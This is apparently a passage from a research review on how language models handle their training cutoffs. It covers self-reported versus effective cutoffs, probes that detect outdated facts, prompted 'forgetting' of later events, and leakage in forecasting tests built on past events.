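These denials aren't necessarily false. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but chose the right option, $55.51. A person who roughly remembered the price might also choose correctly and still reasonably say they didn't know it. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time and claimed knowledge 5% of the time. It was much smaller for interest-rate decisions, which are easier to remember exactly.

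Qian and colleagues then asked models to predict each value, with and without an instruction to answer as if it were the last day of the previous month.

| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, with date | Correct, no date | Correct, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |

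The date almost eliminated claims of knowledge in three of the four models but did not noticeably change any model's accuracy. The models presented remembered values as predictions.

The results also give each model an effective cutoff, the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed closer to its 2015–2020 level than to chance. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. GPT-5's self-reported cutoff was October 2024, so models don't always place their cutoffs too early. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell after mid-2021, but its claimed knowledge extended to early 2023. In *LLMLagBench*, the same model's accuracy on news dropped in February and September 2023. An effective cutoff therefore depends on the kind of fact, and a model may answer correctly about the main news of 2023 but not about the monthly exchange rates of 2022.

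### Signs of outdated facts in the activations

A model's activations may contain information about its cutoff that does not appear in its answers. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked in the activations for a sign that a fact had changed since training. They asked six models, with cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, who held certain posts or owned certain companies in a given year. They labelled a fact as changed if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation at the start of the model's reply.

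The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. They reached 0.94 to 0.98, but a probe could succeed by detecting the year in the prompt. A fact counts as changed only if it changed after the cutoff, so questions about later years more often concern changed facts. When Elbadry and colleagues used only questions about years after the cutoff, the scores fell to between 0.83 and 0.95. Measures of the model's uncertainty stayed close to chance, which suggests that models give outdated answers as confidently as current ones.

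It is unclear how a model could represent a change that happened after its training, so the probe may instead detect how likely a fact is to change. The data included both football coaches and company owners, for instance, and clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. To rule out such clues, Elbadry and colleagues asked pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The probe's score was higher in the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the model's training and not only on the question. It could still come from the year, if one model's data covered that year and the other's did not.

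The direction also had little effect on the answers unless the researchers amplified it, so the model seems to contain this information but mostly not use it. If a model did use such a signal, it could behave differently after its cutoff than in tests based on older events.

### Telling a model to forget

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could give GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B an earlier knowledge cutoff just by asking for it. The instruction worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who was president, and for about 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed.

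It worked for only 19.2% of questions in which a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should not know that the pandemic delayed them to 2021. The models usually gave the later date anyway.

On the questions about facts and indirect effects, a success meant only that the model's answer changed. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, also counted how often the new answer was right. GPT-4o was right on 50.5% of the indirect questions. Its accuracy rose to 66.4% when it first had to state its cutoff and recall relevant facts with their years. Accuracy fell to 25.1% when it was asked to think step by step, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

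The two studies found different results for how well the basic instruction works. With the same prompt and the looser measure, GPT-4o changed its answer to 14% of the indirect questions in the earlier study and 57% in the later one. Asai and colleagues used only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference. Still, results that vary this much are weak evidence about prompted cutoffs in general.

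They also built a test from 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. Given a cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, the model had to deny that the event had occurred. It did so 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 89.5% with the added recall steps. Since the right answer was always no, a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test therefore measures whether a model follows the instruction, not whether it can tell events before the cutoff from events after it.

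### Forecasting tests on past events

These failures matter most when researchers test forecasting. Waiting for new events takes months or years, so they often ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. If the model learned the outcome during training, its score measures memory as well as forecasting skill.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows how much difference this makes. It uses the Brier score,

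B = (p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. An instruction to ignore later knowledge left about half of the gap between questions from before and after the models' cutoffs. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Elections may be harder to suppress because so much text describes their results.

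A comparison of two models counts against the explanation that questions about later events are just harder. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to roughly the end of that year, scored 0.136. On events too late for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23, so DeepSeek's advantage appeared only where its training data could have included the outcomes.

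Models trained to reason before answering were worse at ignoring what they knew. No reference to anything after the assigned date appeared in 98.8% of their written reasoning, but their gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097 compared with 0.067). Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models changed their answers to indirect questions much more often than other models did. The two results are compatible, because a model can avoid mentioning an outcome while its probabilities still reflect it.

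Using only events after the developer's stated cutoff is safer but not certain to work. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish that date to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, and finetuning examples can be newer. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the date of a meeting in November 2023, a month after its stated cutoff, by telling it its cutoff was later. But the model could have guessed the date, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.

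The release date is a firmer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later update the model or add news to its system prompt. Even then, other parts of a test can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for "jan 6" to results from before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date became politically important only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test held in 2025 includes a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because nobody could confirm a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

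Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's effective cutoff on facts similar to those in the test, and leaving a margin between that cutoff and the events tested. This leaves the fewest usable events for the newest models. Training a model only on text from before a chosen date would avoid this problem, but the small models they tested that were trained this way scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.
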